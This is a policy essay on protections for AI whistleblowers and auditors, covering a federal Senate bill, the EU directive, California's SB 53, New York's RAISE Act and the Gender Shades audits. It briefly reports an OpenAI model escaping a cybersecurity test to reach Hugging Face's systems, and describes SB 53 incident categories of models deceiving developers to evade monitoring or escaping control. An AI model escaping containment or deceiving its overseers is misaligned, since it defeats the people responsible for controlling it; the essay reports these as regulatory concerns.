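Two imaginary employees, Ana and Ben, show how the definitions would work. Ana tests models at a frontier developer. She finds that the newest model will guide a user through an attack on a city's water supply controls, and she can reproduce the result. Her manager releases the model anyway. She writes to a Senate committee, and the company fires her.

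Ben works for a company that sells hiring software. He finds that its model rejects Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same qualifications. His manager keeps selling it. Ben reports this to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, and the company fires him too.

The bill protects both of them, for different reasons. Ana's employer may not have broken any law, so she relies on the danger clause. A repeatable test of a particular attack is good evidence that a danger is "substantial and specific", while a general fear that models are becoming too powerful probably isn't.

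Ben relies on the clause that protects reports of any federal violation related to the use of AI, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in employment. The clause applies even though the customers, not his employer, make the hiring decisions. He probably could not use the danger clause, because an unfair rejection is not obviously a threat to public safety or health.

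Ben's protection depends on a statute that Congress passed decades before anyone sold such software. If the model instead marked down everyone who had been out of work for a year, which federal law generally allows, he would have neither a violation nor a danger to report. An ethics researcher at a hospital who found that a model was sending sick Black patients home too early would have a stronger claim to protection, because she could argue that the model endangered public health.

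Gitau and colleagues find two problems with the definitions. One is that the bill covers violations of federal but not state law, although California, New York, Colorado and Illinois have passed or considered their own AI statutes. A researcher who reported that her company was ignoring California's safety rules, or a state rule against biased algorithms, could not rely on the violation clause. This gap affects safety and ethics advocates about equally.

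The other problem is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which mostly affects people like Ana. The law protecting federal employees also refers to a "substantial and specific danger", a phrase courts have interpreted for three decades, but it has no condition about the employer's response. Gitau and colleagues think the addition would require a whistleblower to show both that there was a danger and that the company handled it badly. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a company could point to some cosmetic measure and argue that Ana was not protected. If the company had fired her on the day she first raised the problem, it could also argue that it had not yet had a chance to respond.

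The reasonable-belief standard makes this somewhat less of a problem, since Ana would need only good grounds, not proof, for thinking the response inadequate. The phrase may also have a sensible purpose, to exclude complaints about dangers that a company is already dealing with. Even so, the outcomes of early cases would be hard to predict, and a worker deciding whether to risk her job needs to know whether the law would protect her.

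The bill is procedural, but it does not treat all harms alike. Where no federal law applies, it protects warnings about safety, health and national security, but not warnings about unfairness, surveillance or badly paid data work. It would probably not have helped Timnit Gebru in 2020, since publishing a paper is not one of the protected channels.

### The sponsors and the 22 groups

Grassley's five original co-sponsors were Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz, so the Senate bill began with three sponsors from each party. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led the House companion bill, H.R. 3460.

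They supported it for different reasons. According to Hansen in MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Obernolte called protecting people who report security flaws "a matter of national security". Coons was more concerned that regulators and independent researchers know far less about a product's harms than the company that makes it. The Office of Senator Coons (2025) presented the bill alongside his Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which aims to give outsiders information that only technology companies now hold.

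In autumn 2024 Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the AI Civil Rights Act, a bill closer to the concerns of ethics advocates that also gave whistleblowers some protection against retaliation. It never left committee. A 2025 version, which would protect people from biased algorithms and let them sue, had not advanced beyond introduction by June 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). That approach would help someone like Ben by prohibiting more kinds of discrimination.

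In June 2025, 22 groups sent a letter supporting Grassley's bill to Bill Cassidy, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for it. They argued that insiders had repeatedly warned the public before regulators did, often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". Their examples included the release of powerful AI models without proper safeguards, and data on harm to young people online. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists all 22 groups.

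This table sorts the groups by main cause, which takes some judgement because several work on more than one subject. It counts labour organisations with the ethics and civil-rights groups because abuse of workers is one of the present harms that ethics advocates care about.

| Main cause | Number | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | 5 | National Whistleblower Center, Government Accountability Project, Psst.org, The Anti-Fraud Coalition, The Signals Network |
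| AI safety | 3 | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI, Secure AI Project |
| Ethics, civil rights or labour | 5 | Center for Democracy & Technology, Demand Progress, National Employment Law Project, Public Knowledge, Working Partnerships USA |
| Other, including consumer, youth and technology-reform groups | 9 | Center for Humane Technology, Center for Youth and AI, CoFund, Design It For Us Coalition, National Consumers League, National Decency Coalition, NoSo November, The Tech Oversight Project, Young People's Alliance |

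Some of these labels are debatable. Encode AI, formerly Encode Justice, was the Future of Life Institute's partner in the October 2023 joint letter, and like Americans for Responsible Innovation it works on both present and future harms. Relabeling a few groups would change the counts, but still no one camp would dominate this letter.

The groups most closely identified with AI safety, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, did not sign the letter. Neither did those most closely identified with AI ethics, DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League, though both sides could have accepted it. Whistleblower groups drove much of the campaign, and the National Whistleblower Center asked the public to write to Congress. This looks more like a whistleblowing coalition that some safety and ethics groups joined than an alliance they built themselves.

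In December 2025 a whistleblower coalition published another letter, which again supported the bill and opposed preemption, the replacement of state AI laws by federal law. Six months later, two House members proposed combining preemption with whistleblower protection.

### Three routes through Congress

The Senate bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025) and stalled there. Thirteen months later, in mid-June 2026, Steptoe's tracker still listed both the bill and its House companion as "introduced".

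In June 2026, Grassley and Coons then proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027. Congress treats the NDAA, the annual defence bill, as essential, so sponsors of stalled bills often try to attach them to it. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They praised it for covering contractors as well as employees, though the original bill already covers independent contractors.

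Grassley and Coons filed amendment 6115 on 24 June, one of more than 200 that senators filed that day (Congressional Record, 2026). It was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning the Senate could take it up later but had not debated it. Most amendments filed this way never receive a vote. That autumn, Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to add AI provisions to the defence bill. No vote on amendment 6115 had been reported by early December.

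The third route was a much larger bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026. Its section 113 has the same heading as the main section of Grassley's bill, "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers". According to Sayidali and colleagues, the section shares the main strengths of Grassley's bill, including the reasonable-belief standard, protection for reports inside and outside the company, and the bar on forced arbitration. They were a little less enthusiastic about the draft as a whole, calling it a step forward "to an extent".

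Whistleblower protection in this draft comes with a drawback, especially for safety advocates, because Section 121 would override state laws on the development of AI models. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the override would last three years and cover the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI, and their general laws on privacy, civil rights and consumer protection would remain in force.

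Ethics advocates would therefore keep many of the state laws they use, while safety advocates would lose theirs for three years. In return, safety advocates would get a federal requirement that frontier developers publish information and submit to outside audits. The audits would cover "catastrophic risk", with the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53, but not discrimination. The two groups could easily disagree about whether to support this package, even if they agree completely about whistleblowers.

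By late July the House had a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act. It took its audits and transparency reports for frontier developers from the larger draft, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, called for a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. He also wanted new language on containing AI systems because of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. Sayidali and colleagues still described the Great American AI Act as a draft that month. Because the FRONTIER Act is a separate bill, Congress could adopt the audits without the larger draft's whistleblower section.

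### What the proposals leave out

Sayidali, Abra Ganz and Karl Koch, who all work on whistleblowing or AI policy, published their assessment on 20 August 2026. They supported the proposals but identified three gaps.

The first is that the protection comes too late. An employer could not enforce a secrecy agreement against someone who had made a protected report, but it could still ask employees to sign one. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that broad agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced.

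The Securities and Exchange Commission can already punish a company under Rule 21F-17 for imposing an agreement that impedes reports to the commission, even if the agreement never silenced anyone. The commission brought a record number of such cases in fiscal year 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. A similar rule for AI would let a regulator act against an agreement like OpenAI's exit agreement before any employee had to risk their savings by refusing to sign.

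The second gap is in the protection of outsiders. The bill covers only people whom an employer pays, but developers also rely on unpaid academics and invited red teamers, and on the staff of outside evaluators such as METR. If an evaluator's employee reported that a developer had published only its flattering test results, the bill would stop her own employer from punishing her, but it would not stop the developer from ending the evaluator's access to its models. That threat could persuade the evaluator to keep quiet in future. Researchers who test models without an invitation would still depend on the kind of voluntary safe harbor that the 2024 open letter requested.

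Grassley has seen a narrow definition weaken a whistleblower law before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud against shareholders. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department read it so strictly that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases failed, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy, who had written the provision, protested, and Congress extended it to subsidiaries in 2010. To avoid repeating the problem, Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This would cover commissioned evaluators, but not an artist with an ordinary Midjourney subscription.

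The third gap is equity. Employees of private AI companies often cannot sell their shares unless the company arranges a sale, which gives the company leverage over them even after they leave. A court might decide that cancelling a former employee's shares counts as retaliation, or it might consider the shares too hard to value. Sayidali and colleagues want a sentence added to the bill to settle the question. The omission is strange because the threat to Daniel Kokotajlo's equity did much to bring about the bill.

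Gitau and colleagues go further. They would bar employers from using visa holders' immigration status to retaliate against them, allow public disclosure when other channels fail or the danger is imminent, and presume retaliation if an employer acts against a whistleblower within 90 days of a report. They also propose fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, which is up to $200 million for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The change on equity would be easy to add to a bill with sponsors from both parties, but fines on that scale could lead some sponsors to withdraw their support.

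### The European approach

The European Union protects AI whistleblowers through a general law, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Article 87 of the AI Act extended the directive to cover breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The European AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

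The directive is stronger than Grassley's bill in several ways. It covers volunteers, job applicants and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, so it protects some of the outsiders whom the bill omits. A worker may go public if the authorities fail to take appropriate action, normally within three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. Once she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it had another reason for its actions.

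It is weaker in one respect, because it has no general clause about dangers. It protects only workers who report a breach of EU law or conduct that defeats the law's purpose. This matters less than it would in the United States because the AI Act regulates so much. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risks of serious harm, so Ana could report that her employer had ignored her test. The Act also classes hiring software as high-risk, so once the rules for high-risk systems apply, Ben could report that his employer had failed to check its data for bias.

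European legislators protected both employees in two steps. They first settled which risks developers must address, including discrimination and the dangers of very capable models, and then extended an existing whistleblower directive to cover violations of those rules. Grassley's bill would protect Ana without legislators having to agree on those risks first. The directive works through the national laws of EU member states, so it would be of little use to an engineer fired in San Francisco.

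## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, had been in force for almost a year by December 2026, while the federal whistleblower proposals were still before Congress. The law requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects some employees who warn of danger. New York's similar Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Trade unions, privacy campaigners and children's groups supported SB 53 alongside AI safety advocates. But SB 53 deals almost entirely with catastrophes, and some early supporters were unhappy with the final text.

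### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, first tried to regulate these models in 2024 with a much stronger bill, SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes the earlier bill's terms. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to adopt safety protocols and be able to shut the whole system down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and an outside auditor would have checked its compliance. If a model killed someone or damaged property, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

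SB 1047 went beyond procedural demands because it banned the release of dangerous models, a ban that people who thought an AI catastrophe far-fetched had little reason to want. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill with Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, an economic-justice group. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic decided that its benefits probably outweighed its costs but did not formally endorse it. The San Francisco Public Press, a local nonprofit news organisation, counted 165 industry opponents.

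Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a high-risk environment. Ethics advocates often make much the same argument about AI in hiring or policing. But the law Newsom signed a year later also covers only the largest models, regardless of how people use them.

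### The working group's report

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead a group of experts and recommend another approach. The group published its conclusions on 17 June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

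Several contributors had worked on the campaigns for transparency and outside testing. Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers, and Percy Liang, a senior adviser, had launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index and joined Longpre and colleagues in proposing the safe harbor. The writing group included Ruth Appel, who had helped argue for a shared system for reporting AI flaws, and Deb Raji, who had co-written the original model card paper and signed the safe harbor letter. It also included an Alexander Wan of Stanford. The 2025 index lists a first author of the same name but gives his university as Berkeley.

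The draft's reviewers came from both camps. They included Bengio, who had endorsed the "Right to Warn" letter, and Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the safe harbor paper. Helen Toner and David Evan Harris, two of the four witnesses at the September 2024 Senate hearing, also commented on it.

Bommasani and colleagues called their approach "trust but verify". Developers would publish more about their data, their safety and security practices, their tests and the effects of their models, and outsiders would check that information. The report favored using independent evaluators as well as company testers because thousands of people are willing to do the work, they have more varied backgrounds than a company's staff, and they have no commercial ties to the developer. It endorsed a safe harbor for them and cited the 2024 open letter. It also suggested that legislators consider protecting whistleblowers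 who report risky conduct that breaks no law.

The report did not cover AI's effects on jobs or the environmental impact of data centres, both of which are important to many ethics advocates. The group understood Newsom's request to be mainly about the governance of frontier models.

The sponsors of SB 53 presented it as putting the report into law, but it does so only in part. Bommasani and colleagues had listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as "key instruments to increase transparency". Legislators copied that sentence almost word for word into the opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), but left out third-party evaluations. The law has no safe harbor for outside researchers, so it would not have helped Reid Southen when Midjourney closed his accounts. It also has no requirements on training data, although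 a separate California law already required developers of generative AI to publish documentation about theirs from 2026.

### What developers must do

The first version of SB 53, in early 2025, was a modest bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* recorded no timely opposition to it. In July, Wiener amended the bill to add disclosure rules that drew on the working group's recommendations. Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, welcomed the amendments.

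Under the final law, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A large frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, including the revenue of its affiliates. Large frontier developers have three main duties of disclosure:

- They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased models from theft and use outside evaluators. They must review it every year and justify any important change within 30 days.
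- With each new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card.
- They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The default is every three months.

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

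- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

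The law mostly holds companies to standards they write for themselves. If a large developer's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release, the company breaks the law by releasing a model without those tests, while a rival that never promised them does not. This gives companies a reason to promise less, though the frameworks are public, so critics can compare a weak one with others.

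Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the Attorney General can sue for violations, and the penalty for a large frontier developer is capped at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers don't face this penalty.

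Whistleblower protection under SB 53 has two tiers. "Covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken a law. They may report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with power to investigate. Other employees are protected only when they report a violation of law, which now includes a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on the company's response to a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

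SB 53 is stronger than Senator Grassley's federal bill in one respect, because it bars a frontier developer from entering into a contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report. The state doesn't have to wait until the company uses the contract against someone. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

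### Which harms count as catastrophic

SB 53 defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting falls in share prices. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

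These conditions exclude many harms, as the following invented cases show:

| Possible harm | Catastrophic under SB 53? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives a terrorist expert help with a nerve agent that could kill 200 people | Yes | It involves a chemical weapon and more than 50 victims |
| The same model helps with an attack that could kill or injure 40 people | No | There are too few victims |
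| A criminal directs a model in a cyberattack on hospitals that could kill 200 people | No | A human is in charge of the attack |
| A chatbot encourages 60 people to kill themselves over the course of a year | No | The deaths are separate incidents |
| A model rejects thousands of qualified Black job applicants | No | Nobody suffers death, injury or property damage |

Grassley's bill would protect Ana, the imaginary employee who warned that a model could guide a user through an attack on a city's water supply. SB 53 probably would not protect her for reporting that danger alone, however many people might die, because the user would be directing the attack. She would also need reasonable cause to believe that her employer had broken the law, perhaps by ignoring a promise about cyberattacks in its safety framework. SB 53 adds no protection for Ben, who reported a biased hiring model, but he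 could use California's general whistleblower law because racial discrimination in hiring is illegal.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises the threshold even on safety grounds. An employee who sees a danger early can rarely tell whether it would kill 30 people or 300, and may stay silent if her protection depends on the answer. New York's existing whistleblower law covers serious danger to even one person.

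Ethics advocates complain instead that SB 53 deals only with risks that are still disputed. The Assembly committee's analysts wrote that bias, deepfakes, privacy violations and job losses had already done harm, while mass harm from malicious users or loss of control was still being researched and debated. One reply is that other laws already forbid discrimination and some misuse of data, whereas few rules addressed catastrophic risk. But the laws on discrimination and data seldom require developers to publish their own tests for bias.

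### Supporters and opponents

SB 53 had three sponsors: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Encode and Economic Security California Action had also sponsored SB 1047, so at least part of the coalition acted together more than once. The Assembly committee listed more than 50 supporters in September 2025. This table gives examples:

| Position on SB 53 | Type | Examples |
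|---|---|---|
| Support | AI safety | Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research, AI Futures Project, Existential Risk Observatory |
| Support | Labour | California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, a district council of iron workers |
| Support | Privacy, consumer and technology equity | Oakland Privacy, Center for Digital Democracy, TechEquity Action |
| Support | Children and young people | Common Sense Media, Children's Advocacy Institute, Young People's Alliance |
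| Support | Whistleblowing | The Signals Network |
| Support | AI developer | Anthropic |
| Opposed unless amended | Business | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Computer & Communications Industry Association |
| Opposed | Business | Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Consumer Technology Association |

OpenAI, Google and Meta do not appear on the list under their own names, though trade associations lobbied for the technology industry. DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for AI Safety are also missing. They may have had many reasons for not registering a position, so their absence is not evidence that they disliked the bill.

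The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces a joint letter of support from the Secure AI Project and a group of technology-equity organisations. The groups argued that companies were managing severe risks without having to tell the public how, and noted that some of the required disclosures resembled questions in the Transparency Index. Their letter is a good example of agreement on procedure, but the risks it names are hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, not discrimination or working conditions.

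CalCompute may have made the bill more attractive to labour and ethics groups. The 14-member body that plans it must include three members from labour organisations and three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. This part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would legally require practices that it and other large developers already followed, so that competition would not tempt them to disclose less. Anthropic contrasted this approach with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

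The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted the working group to argue against the bill. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against thresholds based on a company's size, because a small company can build a dangerous model, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown how influential a small company could be. SB 53 nevertheless applies its main duties only to companies with high revenue. The objection was fair, although the same associations also wanted lighter duties for large companies. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They also argued that whistleblower law should stay limited to illegal acts, because people disagree about what counts as a danger.

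California's Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May. It approved the final text by 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

### The late amendments

The list of supporters is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wiener amended the bill heavily on 5 September, about a week before the final votes. The committee's analysts warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, and said the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. The amendments removed the independent audits due to start in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and made companies' assessments of the risks from internal use confidential.

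They also narrowed the whistleblower rules. In July the bill still protected contractors as well as employees, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A Public Press investigation published on 29 December 2025 compared the drafts and found that early versions protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, while the final version protected warnings about catastrophe only if they came from employees in safety roles. Contractors, who often outnumber employees in the industry, lost their protection entirely. Many of them do red teaming, so the final version leaves out many people whose job is to find dangers.

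Two early supporters told the newspaper they regretted the change. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network said the narrower definition threatened transparency and accountability. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy had supported the bill partly for its broad whistleblower rules. She said if California never signed another AI safety law, this one would be "nowhere near good enough".

Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended the compromise, saying that companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity, and that some people might use the protection unfairly if too many had it. The sponsors wanted to protect the public while taking those worries seriously. The Institute for Law & AI also acknowledges a practical argument for the limit, which is that safety staff are probably best placed to judge a catastrophic risk. But this doesn't justify excluding a contractor who does the same work as a protected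 employee. The risk to trade secrets doesn't justify it either, since the law protects reports to officials and managers, not to newspapers.

Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office would not say who had asked for them. A spokesman confirmed that Wiener had talked with TechNet and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". At the 2024 Senate hearing, Harris had described lobbyists who arrive at the last minute and make a well-intentioned bill meaningless.

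The investigation overstates two points. The law protects covered employees who have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic danger exists, but the investigation presents them as unprotected until harm has occurred. Bommasani and colleagues only set out the advantages and drawbacks of protecting contractors, but the investigation says that the working group recommended it.

The courts will decide how many employees lost protection. The Institute for Law & AI thinks "covered employee" could include everyone working on information security, or only a small team dealing with catastrophic risk. Whistleblowers may also have trouble getting compensation. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that gaps in the remedies will make lawsuits long and expensive. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000.

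One of the bill's sponsors defended a compromise that a privacy group and a whistleblower group regretted. Some of the most detailed criticism came from people who wanted better reporting of catastrophic risks, so the dispute was not simply between safety and ethics advocates. But the groups that cared most about whistleblowers had little influence over the final compromise.

### New York's RAISE Act

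New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. That version had larger fines, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and protected contractors as well as employees who reported risks.

Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide whether to sign the RAISE Act. The Public Press reported that OpenAI lobbied her to bring the bill into line with SB 53, as did Leading the Future, a political committee funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hochul then proposed replacing the bill's entire text with language taken almost word for word from California's law. The bill's sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, resisted, and she signed a negotiated version in December.

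The two laws now have much in common. By November 2026, New York had opened registration for developers, and the trade publication The Paypers had described the state's final rules in *New York RAISE Act*.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | $500 million | $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes |
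| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million |

New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, while California's SB 53 normally allows 15 days. The shorter deadline gives officials a better chance to limit the damage, but the company will know less when it writes the report.

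The Public Press credited Gounardes and Bores with preserving stronger rules than California's. New York's deadline is stricter, but the maximum fine for a first violation is 90 percent lower than in the version legislators passed.

New York will rely on its existing state law to protect whistleblowers. That law already covers contractors and protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. An engineer in New York who reports a danger to 20 people therefore has better protection than one in San Francisco, even though only California wrote whistleblower rules specifically for AI.

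### The first year of SB 53

From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to report annually on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General to report annually on whistleblower reports. Both will publish only anonymised totals, and the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. In early December 2026, near the end of the law's first year, the public therefore had no official figures for how many incidents developers had reported or how many employees had come forward.

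It is unclear which companies must comply. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was known to also meet the revenue threshold. More companies have probably passed the computing threshold since then, but SB 53 does not require developers to disclose how much computing power they used, and few do so voluntarily.

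The safety frameworks and model reports are the law's most visible result. The effect of requiring them is hard to measure, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already published similar documents voluntarily. If the law works as Anthropic hoped, it will mainly prevent companies from publishing less in the future, and one year is too short to test that.

The reporting duty may not cover the incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached Hugging Face's systems, though a safety advocate would surely want the state to hear about such an event. Unless the incident caused death, injury or a catastrophe, OpenAI would have had to report it only if the model had both deceived the company to get around its controls and shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Escaping through an unknown software flaw may not count as deception.

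Enforcement also depends on money and expertise. The California Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not do the work without new funds. The Institute for Law & AI says that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour after a report. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a warning unless someone has broken the law.

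### Federal attempts to override state laws

While California was preparing SB 53, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. When the California Governor's Office (2025) released the working group's report in June, it also attacked the federal budget bill containing the moratorium, saying the bill would gut laws against scams and AI-generated child pornography. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium.

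President Trump turned to an executive order on 11 December 2025, against "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". According to the Public Press, it directed the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI laws and threatened to withhold money for high-speed internet from states that did not comply. The order could not itself repeal SB 53, since that requires a court ruling or an act of Congress.

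There is a reasonable case for a single national rule. From January 2027, a developer will have to meet different deadlines in California and New York for the same model. Anthropic supported SB 53 but said it would prefer federal regulation. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted states to harmonise their rules. California's legislators accepted this argument within their own state, where SB 53 overrides city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The law also lets a developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the Office of Emergency Services finds the federal rule at least as strict.

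The case for federal preemption is much weaker if nothing replaces the state laws. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026 would at least have replaced the state frontier laws with federal disclosure and audit duties for three years. Congress had not passed it by early December. SB 53 remained in force, and New York was preparing to enforce the RAISE Act from January.

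## Independent audits, from hiring software to frontier models

In an audit, an outside party checks an AI system, or the company that runs it, against stated criteria. California's legislators removed an independent audit requirement from SB 53 shortly before passing it. In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first state law that requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. AI ethics researchers were auditing commercial products by 2018, and New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, so there is already some evidence about what makes audits work or fail.

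### What an audit needs

Financial auditing is the usual model for AI audits. An accountant compares a company's books with published accounting rules. She can demand invoices and bank statements, she owns no shares in the company, and if she refuses to approve the accounts, investors and regulators take notice. An AI audit also needs criteria, access, an auditor whom the client does not control, and consequences for bad results.

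*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that American and European laws require audits but are often vague about what auditing an AI system means. If the criteria are vague, an auditor can report "no significant concerns" without readers knowing what would have counted as a significant concern.

An auditor's access and independence also depend on who starts the audit. A company that commissions an audit can open its records to the auditor, but it also chooses and pays her and may decide whether anyone else reads the result. An adversarial auditor picks her own target and publishes whatever she finds, but she usually sees only what a customer sees and may lose her account for investigating. Because of that risk, researchers asked for a safe harbor in 2024.

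### The Gender Shades audit

The best-known adversarial audit of an AI product is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, who was then at Microsoft. They tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Most existing sets of test photographs contained mainly light-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru gathered 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and labelled each by skin type.

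Overall, the three products were right 88 to 94 percent of the time, but their error rates were below 1 percent for light-skinned men and 21 to 35 percent for dark-skinned women. The auditors could discover this without the companies' cooperation, as long as they could submit photographs.

Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then measured the audit's effect. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), they ran the same photographs through newer versions of the three products, and also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table shows how often each product misclassified dark-skinned women.

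| Company | First audit | Retest in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

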